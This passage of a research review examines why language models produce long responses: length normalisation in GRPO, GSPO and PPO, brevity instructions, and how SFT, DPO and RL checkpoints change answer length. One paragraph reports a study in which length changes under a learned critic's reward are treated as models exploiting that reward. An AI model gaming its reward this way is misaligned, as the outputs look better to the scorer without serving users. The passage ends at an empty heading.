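Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, removed the division by length from a different algorithm, GSPO, and got the opposite result. GSPO divides by length as GRPO does, but it uses one probability ratio for the whole response and clips whole responses instead of single tokens. When they trained the same vision-language model with each algorithm and kept all other settings equal, responses got longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO.

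The researchers think this happens because GSPO's clipping discards more wrong responses than right ones, so right responses dominate the training, and dividing their loss by length favours shorter ones. The researchers multiplied each response's loss by its length to cancel the division.

| Model | Tokens, GSPO | Tokens, corrected | AIME 2024 accuracy, GSPO | AIME 2024 accuracy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
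| Qwen2.5-7B | 2,611 | 3,940 | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,757 | 11,014 | 76.7% | 83.6% |

So the effect of dividing by length on response length depends on whether right or wrong responses have more influence on the update. In ordinary GRPO, the advantages in a group always add up to zero, and Liu, Yin and colleagues think right and wrong responses are balanced enough for the bias to matter little. Liu, Chen and colleagues think it matters a good deal. Dividing by length may also have helped double the length of chat answers when Li and colleagues used GRPO, although changing the reward was enough to prevent that.

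The training questions also affect response length. When Liu, Yin and colleagues used GSPO to train the vision-language model on one set of science and maths questions, its responses got shorter, but they got longer when the team added 17,000 maths problems that need more complex reasoning.

Researchers haven't agreed on a replacement. A common alternative averages over all the tokens in the group, so every token has the same weight. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, point out that this lets either the right or the wrong responses dominate, whichever are longer. If wrong responses average 1,000 tokens and right ones 500, the wrong ones have twice the weight. In their tests, averaging over all tokens generally did better with one model and averaging within each response with another. The practitioners' guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends averaging within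 each response if length gradually rises while accuracy stays flat, although Dr. GRPO removes that step.

### Wrong answers and PPO

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, object that Liu, Chen and colleagues' explanation accounts for a longer response's larger divisor but not for its extra tokens, whose penalties also count toward the total. In the example above, the total penalty was 1 at either length. Fatemi and colleagues offer a different argument, mainly about PPO.

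PPO trains a second network, the value network, to predict the final reward from the text so far. Each token gets its own advantage,

Aₜ = δₜ + λ·δₜ₊₁ + λ²·δₜ₊₂ + …

where δₜ is the change in the prediction after token t. At the last token, δ is R, the gap between the actual reward and the prediction. Developers often set λ to 0.95, so R counts in full for the last token, 95% for the one before it and less than 1% for a token 100 places earlier. If the predictions hardly change before the end, the advantages in any long response add up to about R/(1 − λ), or 20R. Averaged over T tokens, the loss is roughly

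−R / ( T·(1 − λ) )

For a wrong response with R = −1, this gives a loss of 0.2 at 100 tokens and 0.02 at 1,000. Training adjusts the model to lower the loss, so Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours longer responses when the model is wrong. For a right response with R = +1, the losses are −0.2 and −0.02, which favours the shorter response.

To test this, they trained a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on four olympiad problems that it had never solved in extensive sampling. Every response received the same reward of −0.5. Responses still got longer, and the loss fell as they did. The extra reasoning can't have been reinforced for finding right answers, because there were none. This is the clearest evidence that responses can grow even when the added length doesn't improve accuracy and no judge prefers it.

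The theorem explains this less fully than it seems to. It compares the losses of responses that differ in length, but training acts on the probabilities of tokens and doesn't choose between whole responses. It also assumes that R stays negative, but R would shrink to zero if the value network learned that these problems always end in failure and so predicted −0.5. The theorem also depends on dividing by length, since otherwise the total would be about 20R for a long response of any length. The two explanations therefore have more in common than the dispute suggests.

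They differ more clearly on GRPO. If every response in a group is wrong, every advantage is zero, so the reward gives no training signal. When Fatemi and colleagues trained the same model with GRPO on four unsolvable problems, only the penalty for drifting from the original model remained, and responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens.

They argue that when a group contains some right responses, GRPO penalises the end token of each wrong response and so encourages the model to continue. That is true, but GRPO also penalises every other token in those wrong responses, including the ones where the model continued instead of stopping. With equal weights these effects would cancel on average, as in the earlier example, so the unequal weights that Liu, Chen and colleagues identified still seem necessary for a net effect on length.

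The two teams also recommend different remedies. Liu, Chen and colleagues change the loss formula, whereas Fatemi and colleagues change the training problems. Fatemi's team gave the same small model a second phase of PPO on just eight maths problems that it could solve at least occasionally, with no length penalty in the reward.

| Benchmark | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
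|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 4,842 | 1,965 | 84.2% | 81.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 12,104 | 6,752 | 32.5% | 30.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 7,847 | 2,936 | 70.6% | 69.4% |
| MMLU-STEM | 2,597 | 821 | 40.6% | 53.1% |

Average accuracy rose slightly, from 57.0% to 58.4%, but the whole gain came from MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell by one to three points on the three maths benchmarks. A larger model showed the same pattern. Still, the small model used less than half as many tokens with little loss of accuracy, so much of its reasoning was barely needed.

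### When longer reasoning finds more right answers

Responses may also grow because longer reasoning is right more often, and training reinforces whatever is right. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) built a small example of this in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*. They trained transformers from scratch to find the parity of 50 bits. A quarter of the training sequences contained the running parity after each bit before the final answer, and the rest contained only the final answer.

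The models learned the long sequences but could only guess on the short ones. When sampled, they wrote a long, correct response 25% of the time and a short guess 75% of the time. Half of the guesses were right, so overall accuracy was 25% + 37.5% = 62.5%. When the software always took the most probable token, the models wrote short responses and did no better than chance.

Tsilivis and colleagues then switched to reinforcement learning. One of their algorithms, STaR, keeps only the model's right responses and trains on them as if they were ordinary examples. Long responses make up 25 of every 62.5 right ones, or 40%. If a fraction p of the model's responses is long before a round, then afterwards it is

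2p / (1 + p)

which takes the share from 25% to 40%, then 57%, then 73%. Once it passes a third, the most probable response is a long one. Accuracy rose quickly to 100%, while responses grew from 1 token to 50. Tsilivis and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified model. In the experiments, the result also held for GRPO and for an older algorithm called REINFORCE.

Neither of the other explanations easily accounts for the STaR result. STaR discards wrong responses, so the result can't come from training that lengthens them. And if the only effect of training on right responses were to make the model briefer, its responses should have become shorter.

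Transformers tend to favour functions with low sensitivity, and the parity of 50 bits has a sensitivity of 50, the maximum. But each step of the running parity combines only two bits, the previous result and the next input, so it has a sensitivity of 2. The long response replaces one function that is very hard to learn with a series of easy ones. A bias towards simple functions would therefore favour more text here, though not a longer final answer, which is still a single bit.

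Long responses are better by construction in the example, but not necessarily in real training. Tsilivis and colleagues still found a similar pattern with Llama 3.2 3B on school maths. They fine-tuned the model on solutions, only about 5% of which included the reasoning, then trained it with GRPO. It soon matched the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on full reasoning, and its responses grew longer. GRPO's loss formula may have added to this growth.

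### Telling useful reasoning from padding

We'd expect wrong responses to be longer than right ones even if every token helped, because harder problems require more reasoning and also cause more mistakes. In Fatemi and colleagues' data, the small reasoning model averaged 3,518 tokens on MATH-500 when it was right and 11,519 when it was wrong, but this gap doesn't settle whether reasoning is useful.

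Comparing responses to the same problem is better, especially when they also have the same outcome. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) does this for a method that uses a learned critic's score as the reward instead of an automatic check. Among such responses, longer ones tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.43. Training shortened responses by 35% when the researchers left this bias in the reward, and lengthened them by 34% when they applied their full correction. The paper treats both changes as exploitation of the reward, not as evidence about how much reasoning the problems needed.

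A rise in both length and accuracy isn't conclusive either. In *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a new method produced higher accuracy than GRPO but also longer responses (3,275 tokens per response versus 1,208). The paper acknowledges that separating the method's effect from that of length would require a GRPO baseline with matching length or longer training. The same doubt applies to the gains from correcting GSPO.

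A more direct test would be to interrupt a model at several points in its reasoning, make it give a final answer each time, and see where accuracy stops rising. Anything the model writes after that point is padding, in that it doesn't improve the answer. Researchers would need to average over many problems, because a check that changes nothing on one problem may catch a mistake on another.

Phrases such as "let me check again" are weak evidence of useful reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero had reconsidered its work at least once and sampled 100 responses to each. On nearly half of these questions, the responses that included self-reflection were no more accurate than those that didn't. This comparison may understate the benefit of self-reflection, since a model may be more likely to reconsider when its reasoning has already gone wrong. Self-reflection could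 also help during training, by leading the model to solutions it wouldn't otherwise try.

### The same training from two starting points

Training on checkable answers can also shorten responses. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model trained with ordinary GRPO to answer questions about audio ended up writing almost no reasoning.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *DeReason* that whether reinforcement learning makes responses longer or shorter can depend on the model's earlier training. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base on science and maths questions, starting either from the base model or from a version already trained with SFT. Because answers to science questions can take many forms, another language model checked the final answers against reference answers. A language model had also rated how much reasoning each question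 required, from 1 to 5. The paper calls these ratings reward scores in one passage but labels them as difficulty in its charts.

When training started from the SFT model, responses to the hardest questions shrank from about 4,200 tokens to 3,000. When it started from the base model, responses were about 1,200 tokens long at every level of difficulty. Responses to the hardest questions then stayed at that length or grew, while responses to the easiest fell below 500 tokens. Within 40 steps, responses to the hardest questions were more than 1,000 tokens longer than responses to the easiest.

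The base model's results fit all the explanations so far. It presumably got most easy questions right and most hard ones wrong, so dividing the loss by length would shorten its answers to easy questions and lengthen its answers to hard ones. Hard questions also need more reasoning. To separate these explanations, Hu and colleagues would have had to repeat the runs with a different loss formula.

The SFT model's results show that a checkable reward doesn't always lengthen responses, even to hard questions. This model had learned a long style of reasoning from responses written by Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training, and reinforcement learning then shortened its responses. The effect of a training stage has to be measured against the model it started from, because this run alone would suggest that reinforcement learning makes models briefer in general.

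## What happens when models are told to be brief

A prompt can lengthen or shorten the answers of both base and post-trained models without changing their weights. If telling a model to be brief halves the length of its answers, then its architecture and weights don't force it to write long ones. But this test compares two prompts on the same checkpoint, so it can't measure how much any training stage added to the model's usual length.

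### Problems on which large models did badly

An experiment from 2026 seems to show that verbosity makes large models less accurate. It tested 31 models on 1,485 problems in maths, science, common sense and reading comprehension. On 115 of these problems, small models beat large ones by more than five percentage points on average. Three small models and four large ones then answered the 115 problems again with an instruction to be brief, such as a limit of 50 words for a maths solution. The large models' median response fell from 197 tokens to 78, and their accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%. On the maths and science exam questions, they overtook the small models.

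However, large models had already done badly on these problems, so we'd expect some improvement with any new prompt. Suppose a model gets 80% of problems right with any prompt, but the wording determines which ones it misses. On the problems it missed with the first prompt, its accuracy is 0% by definition. If its mistakes with a second prompt are unrelated, its accuracy on those problems will rise to 80%, even if the new prompt doesn't mention length. A fairer test would include a reworded prompt that doesn't mention length and cover the other 1,370 problems, where brevity might lower accuracy.

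Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gain. The selection favoured problems that small models had done well on, but those models' accuracy fell only from about 84% to 81% with the new prompt.

The choice of models also exaggerates the effect. According to the paper, the four large models were chosen partly for their tendency to overthink. They started 44.2 points behind the small models, whereas the gap across the full set was 28.4. It's unclear which models count as large. The paper reports 11 models with at least 70 billion parameters, but its list contains only four, and two of the "large" models in the brevity test are below that size.

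For multiple-choice questions, the brief prompt also changed the answer format. It asked for a letter and one sentence of explanation, while the ordinary prompt gave only the question and the word "Answer". The scoring software marked a response wrong if it couldn't find a clear choice, so asking for a letter could have raised accuracy by itself. The largest gain was on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, with a 95% confidence interval of 43 to 63 points. A manual check of 200 responses found few scoring errors, which makes it less likely that the format change caused the gains but doesn't rule it out.

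The gain was smallest on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, with a confidence interval of 2 to 14 points. BoolQ was also the only benchmark on which responses were significantly longer for the problems that favoured small models, at 121 tokens compared with 104. If excess length were the main cause of the failures, we'd expect BoolQ to gain the most. But its ordinary prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No", so the brief version was hardly stricter.

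The paper suggests RLHF as a plausible origin of the verbosity, and some reward models do favour longer responses. The paper also says that verbosity differs more among post-trained models than among base models. But none of the statistical tests it lists compares post-trained models with base models, even though the 31 models include Llama 3 70B in both forms. One of the four large models in the brevity test, DeepSeek 67B, is listed as a base model. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that RLHF made these models verbose.

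### Brevity instructions on ordinary requests

In *Say Less, Mean Better*, Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026) asked three small post-trained models for complete answers of about 200 words to 330 questions from three chat benchmarks. They didn't select questions that models had failed. The instruction cut the total number of tokens by 45.3%, with reductions ranging from 17.5% for Mistral 7B to 68.4% for Qwen2.5 3B. A judge model's average score fell from 8.42 to 8.07 out of 10, and the share of answers it marked incomplete rose from 14.7% to 22.0%, though it tended to overreport missing parts. So the models could leave out almost half of their text with a small loss of quality.

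Alyosify and colleagues combined the instruction to be brief with a program that makes the end token more likely once an answer gets long, but only where a sentence or block of code is complete. These answers scored 8.04. The original answers, cut to a similar length and trimmed to the last full sentence, scored 6.82. The cut answers kept more of the original content, so the models told to be brief must have written something different from the start. This fits Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues' finding that post-trained models largely set the length of an answer before writing it.

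A length instruction can also make an answer longer. With the combined system, one of Mistral's maths answers grew from 183 tokens to 260. The program can only end an answer sooner, so the 200-word target must have caused the increase.

Models told to be brief leave out some useful text. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux et al., 2025) tested 17 models with questions based partly on satire and other false material, including one about which country would send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. Instructions to be concise significantly affected 11 of the models, lowering their resistance to misinformation by up to 20%. A model can accept a false premise in one word, but it usually needs a sentence or two to correct it.

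Anthropic encountered the same trade-off with its coding tool, according to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. In April 2026, the company added an instruction to the tool because Claude Opus 4.7 was more verbose than its predecessor. The instruction limited text between the model's actions to 25 words, and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic's first tests found no harm, but in a broader set of tests, the instruction lowered performance on one evaluation by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The company removed it after four days. Anthropic lists training and prompting as separate ways to reduce verbosity.

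### Do more capable models write more?

Like the experiment on 115 problems, an audit of computer code suggests that verbosity comes partly from scale. In *AI-Generated Smells*, Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby (2026) had five models solve 90 competitive programming problems and counted the functions longer than standard guidelines recommend. Qwen's 480-billion-parameter coding model wrote 11, its 30-billion-parameter version wrote 7, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 5, while the human solutions had 1. A more detailed prompt with coding standards didn't help, and the largest model's count rose to 13, but the prompt didn't set a maximum function length.

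The audit doesn't isolate any training stage, because it used finished models from several developers. Length also doesn't consistently follow model size, since Llama 3.3 70B wrote no overlong functions. Zhu and colleagues found that on problems too hard for every model, the stronger models wrote long programs that covered many special cases, while the weaker ones wrote short, inadequate programs. Some of the extra length may therefore come from attempts to cover more cases.

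In a second experiment, a team of AI agents wrote 20 larger programs. A program's length in lines correlated at 0.94 with the number of flaws in its overall structure, but a larger program has more places for flaws.

Among reasoning models, the relationship with size can reverse. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) compared versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on maths problems. The larger versions scored higher and wrote shorter responses, and all versions wrote more on harder problems. The length of a model's response may therefore depend on how difficult the problem is for that model.

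### Writing more when uncertain

If models write more when they are unsure, they could be verbose even without a reward for length. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) tested this in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* with 14 models and five sets of questions whose correct answers were at most three words long. They told the models to be as concise as possible and to use a single phrase if they could. They counted any response of more than three tokens as verbose. By this strict standard, GPT-4o was verbose 29% of the time. Verbose responses typically repeated the question, listed several possible answers or added details.

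The researchers then compared recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the response. Recall normally favours longer responses, since they have more chances to include the right words. The table gives the averages across the 14 models.

| Questions | Recall, concise responses | Recall, verbose responses |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers (Qasper) | 62.8% | 42.4% |
| Linked documents (LongBench) | 50.5% | 41.9% |
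| Books and film scripts (NarrativeQA) | 39.0% | 29.7% |
| A fact among 30 documents (NQ30) | 54.6% | 45.3% |
| Exam subjects (MMLU) | 65.8% | 53.1% |

Verbose responses had lower recall in 63 of the 70 combinations of model and question set. Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty in four models and found that it rose with response length. They suggest that when a model is uncertain, no informative first token stands out, so it picks a safe one, such as a word from the question. A response can rarely end there grammatically, so the model has to keep writing. This explanation rests on a few examples, but it shows how uncertainty could delay the end token. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that wrong answers from a Mistral model tended to be longer, and that simple measures of length often detected errors as well as more sophisticated methods did.

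As with wrong answers to maths problems, the extra words need not have caused the mistakes, since harder questions can lead to both longer responses and more errors. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) separated the effects of length and difficulty in written-out reasoning by sampling each of 25 models repeatedly on the same questions. In one Qwen3 model, longer responses were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.25. The researchers then compared pairs of responses that followed the same plan, where one was at least 1.5 times as long as the other. Across 13 reasoning models, the longer response was only half a percentage point less accurate on average. Long responses had looked worse mainly because models wrote more when an attempt was going badly.

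It is still unclear why models write long responses. Pretraining could teach a model to hedge when unsure, as people do, and preference training could strengthen the habit. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare training stages. They also count a response as verbose even if it is only a few tokens too long, so uncertainty may not explain why a confident assistant adds five paragraphs about Jupiter.

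### When models add help after the user has set a limit

In *Boundary Suppression Asymmetry in Post-trained Assistants*, Han (2026) fine-tuned three versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B on the same requests but with different example answers. One set had answers proportionate to the request, another added context and related help to avoid saying too little, and the third gave only the minimum. Han then gave each version 50 new requests in Chinese with three kinds of limit. The table shows the average answer length in characters.

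| Example answers used in training | "Say enough, but don't ramble" | "Stay within the request" | "Don't add unasked help" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate | 23.4 | 22.2 | 24.1 |
| Expansive | 33.8 | 40.4 | 28.6 |
| Minimal | 28.7 | 27.3 | 27.0 |

The version trained on expansive answers wrote the most under every limit, though its lead over the proportionate version under the third limit could be due to chance. Han also started each answer with text that was already sufficient and checked whether the model stopped there. The expansive version stopped at once in 48 of 100 cases, and the proportionate version in 62. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the expansive version did so in 3 cases and the proportionate version in 49.

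Uncertainty did not seem to be the cause. The expansive version's longer answers had lower entropy than its shorter ones, meaning its token predictions were less uncertain. This is weak evidence, though, because text usually becomes more predictable as an answer goes on.

A simpler explanation is that the model copied the length of its examples, as we'd expect from SFT. The expansive examples were usually longer, and Han acknowledges that the experiment did not control for this. This explanation is also consistent with the model continuing after a sufficient answer, since a model that has learned to write long answers would do the same.

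Further SFT on expansive answers raised the proportionate version's average under the first limit from 23 characters to 92, and preference training towards minimal answers cut the expansive version's average from 34 to 14. These later tests used only 12 requests for each limit, but they suggest that both SFT and preference training can change how well a brevity instruction works. A finished assistant that gives short answers on request therefore has an adjustable default length, but we can't tell from its compliance which training stage set that default.

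## Following one model through its training stages

We can look for the stage that set a model's default answer length by comparing the length of its answers before and after each stage. Some developers publish all the checkpoints needed for this. The results can still be misleading, because a change that appears at one stage may depend on an earlier stage.

### What "this stage caused it" can mean

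Suppose a developer runs SFT and then preference training. The effect of SFT on length could mean the change when the developer adds SFT to the base model (the step effect). It could also mean the difference between the finished model and one that had preference training but no SFT (the removal effect). Or it could mean the change from adding SFT, averaged over every order in which the developer might run the stages, which game theorists call a Shapley value.

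These can differ a lot, as an example with invented token counts shows.

| Training (invented example) | Average answer, in tokens |
|---|---|
| Base model | 150 |
| SFT only | 200 |
| Preference training only | 160 |
| Both | 400 |

Here preference training rewards full answers, but the base model rarely answers questions properly, so there is little to reward until SFT has taught it to answer them.

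SFT raises the response length from 150 to 200 tokens, a step effect of 50. Its removal effect is 240, because without it the finished model would write 160 tokens instead of 400. If SFT came after preference training, adding it would also raise the length by 240, so its average effect across the two orders is (50 + 240)/2 = 145.

| Stage | Step effect | Removal effect | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
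| SFT | 50 | 240 | 145 |
| Preference training | 200 | 200 | 105 |

Preference training is the main cause of the long answers when measured by step effects, but SFT is the main cause when measured by removal effects or average effects. The removal effects add up to 440 tokens, although answers grew by only 250, because both effects include the same 190 tokens that appear only when the model goes through both stages.

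The example assumes that both orders end at 400 tokens. In practice, SFT at the end would probably pull answers back towards the length of its training examples. If the reverse order ended at 200 tokens, adding SFT after preference training would add only 40 tokens, and SFT's average effect across the two orders would fall from 145 tokens to 45.

Comparing checkpoints from a single training run measures only step effects, which are the changes in the model from before a stage to after it. Measuring a removal effect, which is how the final model would differ without a given stage, requires skipping that stage and rerunning all the later ones.

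### What the open pipelines report

Tülu 3 has public checkpoints after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable answers. So does Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions built from the same base model. Think writes out its reasoning before answering, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO. The paper gives benchmark scores for each stage; for example, the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 65.1% on a maths benchmark after SFT, 79.6% after DPO and 87.3% at the end of training. But a search found no average answer lengths for the base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of either family.

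*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected at least 30 usable answers to each of 263 requests from each of these checkpoints. But the paper was about how similar the answers were, so it reported length as the difference in characters between two answers. A difference of 500 characters could separate answers of 500 and 1,000 characters, or of 2,500 and 3,000, so these differences can't show which stage made answers longer.

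The base models were the hardest to measure. Qiu and colleagues gave them three example answers because the models tended to be unstable without examples. Even so, a filter for irrelevant, unfinished or garbled text discarded 24% of the Olmo 3 base model's answers when the examples were unformatted and 9% when they were formatted. For most post-trained models, it discarded less than 4%. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) excluded the Olmo 3 base model and two RL-Zero models from its tests of problem solving. Only 7% to 17% of their outputs were valid, and 23% to 67% still hit the token limit after a second attempt. An average length for these models would depend heavily on the token limit.

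Default system prompts, the standing instructions that software often places before a conversation, can also confound comparisons between post-trained checkpoints. Olmo 3 Think's SFT and DPO checkpoints have different default prompts. *Many Solutions, One Answer* found two changes in behaviour between these checkpoints when each used its own prompt, but neither was statistically significant when both used the same one. A change in response length between checkpoints could likewise come from the prompt.

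### How Olmo 3's developers controlled length

Ettinger and colleagues describe several experiments that changed length. They built many of their preference pairs without a judge. A large model wrote the preferred answer and a small model wrote the rejected one, on the assumption that the large model's answer would be better. The large model also tended to write more. In a fifth of these pairs, the preferred answer was at least 564 tokens longer, compared with at least 538 tokens longer in a fifth of the pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged.

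For the Instruct model, the developers removed chat pairs in which the two answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens. DPO produced much shorter answers with the filtered data than with the unfiltered data. Scores on maths benchmarks fell, but the developers almost always preferred the shorter answers when they tried the models. So DPO's effect on length depended on a filter that another developer might not have used.

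The filter lowered accuracy after DPO, but this reversed at the next stage. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on filtered pairs performed better than the one trained on unfiltered pairs. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that a concise model makes better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed per response.

They also ran a removal test. The Instruct model's SFT started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, which had been trained on long written-out reasoning. A version trained without that earlier stage had an average benchmark score of 44.5 instead of 47.8, but its answers were about the same length. Training on long reasoning presumably had a large step effect on length, but its removal effect was close to zero because the next round of SFT taught the model to answer briefly.

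Pretraining data also affected response length. Ettinger and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning to two early base models that had seen different data late in pretraining. One model's responses grew, while the other's stayed about the same length, which the developers attributed to too little reasoning in its data. The effect of reinforcement learning on length therefore depended on earlier training, as it did in *DeReason*, where it depended on whether SFT came first.

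Finally, the developers chose among finished checkpoints partly by response length. They published the one they liked best from several runs, so measuring the model at each stage can't separate the effect of that choice from the effects of training.

### One recipe, two datasets

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers from Olmo 3 to each request and measured how much they differed in meaning, leaving out any written reasoning. The results show how much a training stage's effect on variety depends on the starting point. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

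| Olmo 3 version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

RL-Zero, which had neither SFT nor DPO, kept 93% of the base model's variety.

Both versions in the table went through the same types of training, but DPO removed far more variety from Instruct than from Think. Karouzos and colleagues connect this to the training data. Think's SFT examples came from only two models, so Think had already lost most of its variety before DPO began.

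The −38 for Instruct compares its SFT checkpoint with the base model. But Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint, which had already lost 62% of the variety, so this stage raised variety by 24 points. Whether the effect is negative or positive therefore depends on which checkpoint we compare with. The same could easily be true of length, since this stage must have shortened the Think checkpoint's total output even if it left answers longer than the base model's.

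### Habits that start in SFT

Average length can also hide habits that affect only some requests. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced several such habits in Tülu 3 to its SFT data. Developers assemble this data from many smaller datasets, each meant to teach one skill, and a model can learn accidental patterns in them. For instance, Tülu 3 tends to give very short answers in Malay and Indonesian. When asked in English how many planets the solar system has, it names all eight and explains Pluto's status, but when asked in Malay, it gives the number in one short sentence.

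The researchers followed this habit and two others through the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of the 8-billion-parameter model. The second habit was leaving out introductions such as "Sure, here is the code" when a request contained the words "Write a Python function". The third was using a particular style of maths solution when a question had an elaborate setting. The later stages sometimes strengthened a habit and sometimes weakened it, and the researchers couldn't predict which, but the habits generally didn't disappear.

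This suggests that part of the length of a finished model's answers can come from SFT, even when their average length changes later. But the researchers measured each habit as a difference between two sets of requests, such as the share of short answers in Malay minus the share in English. If DPO made the English answers shorter, the habit would seem to weaken even if the Malay answers stayed the same. The average length in each language at each checkpoint would show which answers changed.

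Murray and colleagues directly tested the cause of another habit. Tülu 3 often ends answers to two-part maths questions with "I hope it is correct", which appears in more than 100,000 of its training examples. When they removed the phrase from the SFT data and retrained, the model never used it, so the habit didn't come from pretraining. The same method would work for length, by replacing the long answers in one dataset with short ones. However, the retrained models had only SFT, so the experiment didn't measure how removing the phrase affects a model that has been through every stage.

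The wording of a request can affect response length as much as a training stage does. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction examples, with labels such as "Context:", but without asking for a short answer. Tülu 3's responses shrank by an average of 70%, often to a single word, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which had different training data, hardly changed. A study of length across stages should therefore include requests in several formats, or researchers could mistake a reaction to one format for a general change.

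### When two stages nearly cancel

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*, report length at each stage for models that use software tools. They started with two already post-trained Qwen3 models, then applied SFT and reinforcement learning. The table gives the average number of tokens per subtask and the accuracy on a tool-use benchmark.

| | Original | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
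|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, tokens | 1,097 | 686 | 899 |
| 32B, tokens | 1,145 | 672 | 1,130 |
| 14B, accuracy | 44.5% | 48.5% | 58.1% |
| 32B, accuracy | 47.9% | 52.1% | 64.3% |

At both sizes, the final model's output length is between the SFT model's and the original model's. For the 32B model, SFT cut the number of tokens by 41%, and reinforcement learning then raised it by 68%. Someone who compared only the original and final models would find a difference of about 1% and might conclude that training had not affected length.

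Tian and colleagues attribute the drop to the concise style of the SFT examples. The later growth is harder to explain. They scored each attempt with

reward = 2pr / (p + r)

where r is the share of subtasks solved and p is the number solved divided by the number of tool calls. A model that solves all four subtasks with four calls gets a reward of 1, and one that needs eight calls gets 0.67. The amount of text doesn't enter the formula. The training also didn't divide each response's loss by its own length, so that feature of ordinary GRPO can't be the cause. The number of steps per subtask barely changed during reinforcement learning, which means that the models wrote more at each step. Since accuracy rose as well, some of this text may have been useful reasoning.

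However, the reward could greatly change the number of turns. When Tian and colleagues rewarded only r and kept everything else the same, the models made more and more tool calls until training collapsed. When they rewarded only p, the number of turns dropped sharply, and training later collapsed too.

*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) reports the opposite sequence. SFT on long solutions to maths and programming problems made a model write much longer outputs about one type of quantum circuit, and many more outputs hit the 32,768-token limit. GRPO then made the outputs shorter. In both studies, SFT moved output length toward that of its training examples, and reinforcement learning moved it back. Neither study ran reinforcement learning without SFT, so they show how length changed at each stage but not how the final length would differ if SFT were removed.

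### Running the stages in different sequences

A stronger design runs the same stages in several sequences. Liu, Xu and colleagues did this for political and social opinions in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (October 2026). They took survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually answer differently. They built 11 training sets, with one group's share of the answers rising from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. Three base models went through five sequences: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by DPO and GRPO in either order.

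Every sequence exaggerated the imbalance in the data when the test covered the same questions as the training. If 70% of the training answers matched one group, for example, more than 70% of the model's answers did. The exaggeration was smallest when DPO came before GRPO and much larger when GRPO came before DPO. The sequence mattered more than the base model.

To apply this to length, researchers could write a long and a short answer to each request and vary the share of long ones in the training set. They could then calculate an average effect for DPO over its two possible positions after SFT:

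½ · [ (L_SD − L_S) + (L_SGD − L_SG) ]

L is the average answer length, and its subscript lists the training stages in order, so L_SGD is the length after SFT, then GRPO, then DPO. The same calculation works for GRPO but not for SFT, which always came first because the models had to learn the answer format before anything else.

The experiment would also test whether SFT copies the lengths in its examples. With opinions, SFT alone exaggerated the majority view, even when the researchers used the model's full probabilities instead of only its most probable answer. If length behaves the same way, a training set with 70% long answers could produce a model that gives long answers 90% of the time. But the result may not carry over to length, because survey questions have a few fixed options, whereas a model can vary its length to suit each request.

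Liu and colleagues also tried to remove preferences that a model had already learned. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data worked whatever the starting preference was. DPO on balanced data left the preference mostly unchanged, and removing a strong preference with DPO required data in which a clear majority of the preferred answers opposed it. If this holds for length, balanced preference data might not be enough to correct a model that SFT has made long-winded.

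A model's training history mattered even when its final preference looked the same. Among Llama models with a Republican preference after three stages, a prompt meant to override the preference flipped it in 15% of cases if the model was neutral after the first stage, but in only 1% if it already had the preference by then. Similarly, two assistants whose answers have the same average length might respond differently to an instruction to be brief, depending on when each learned that length.

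### Swapping data between base models

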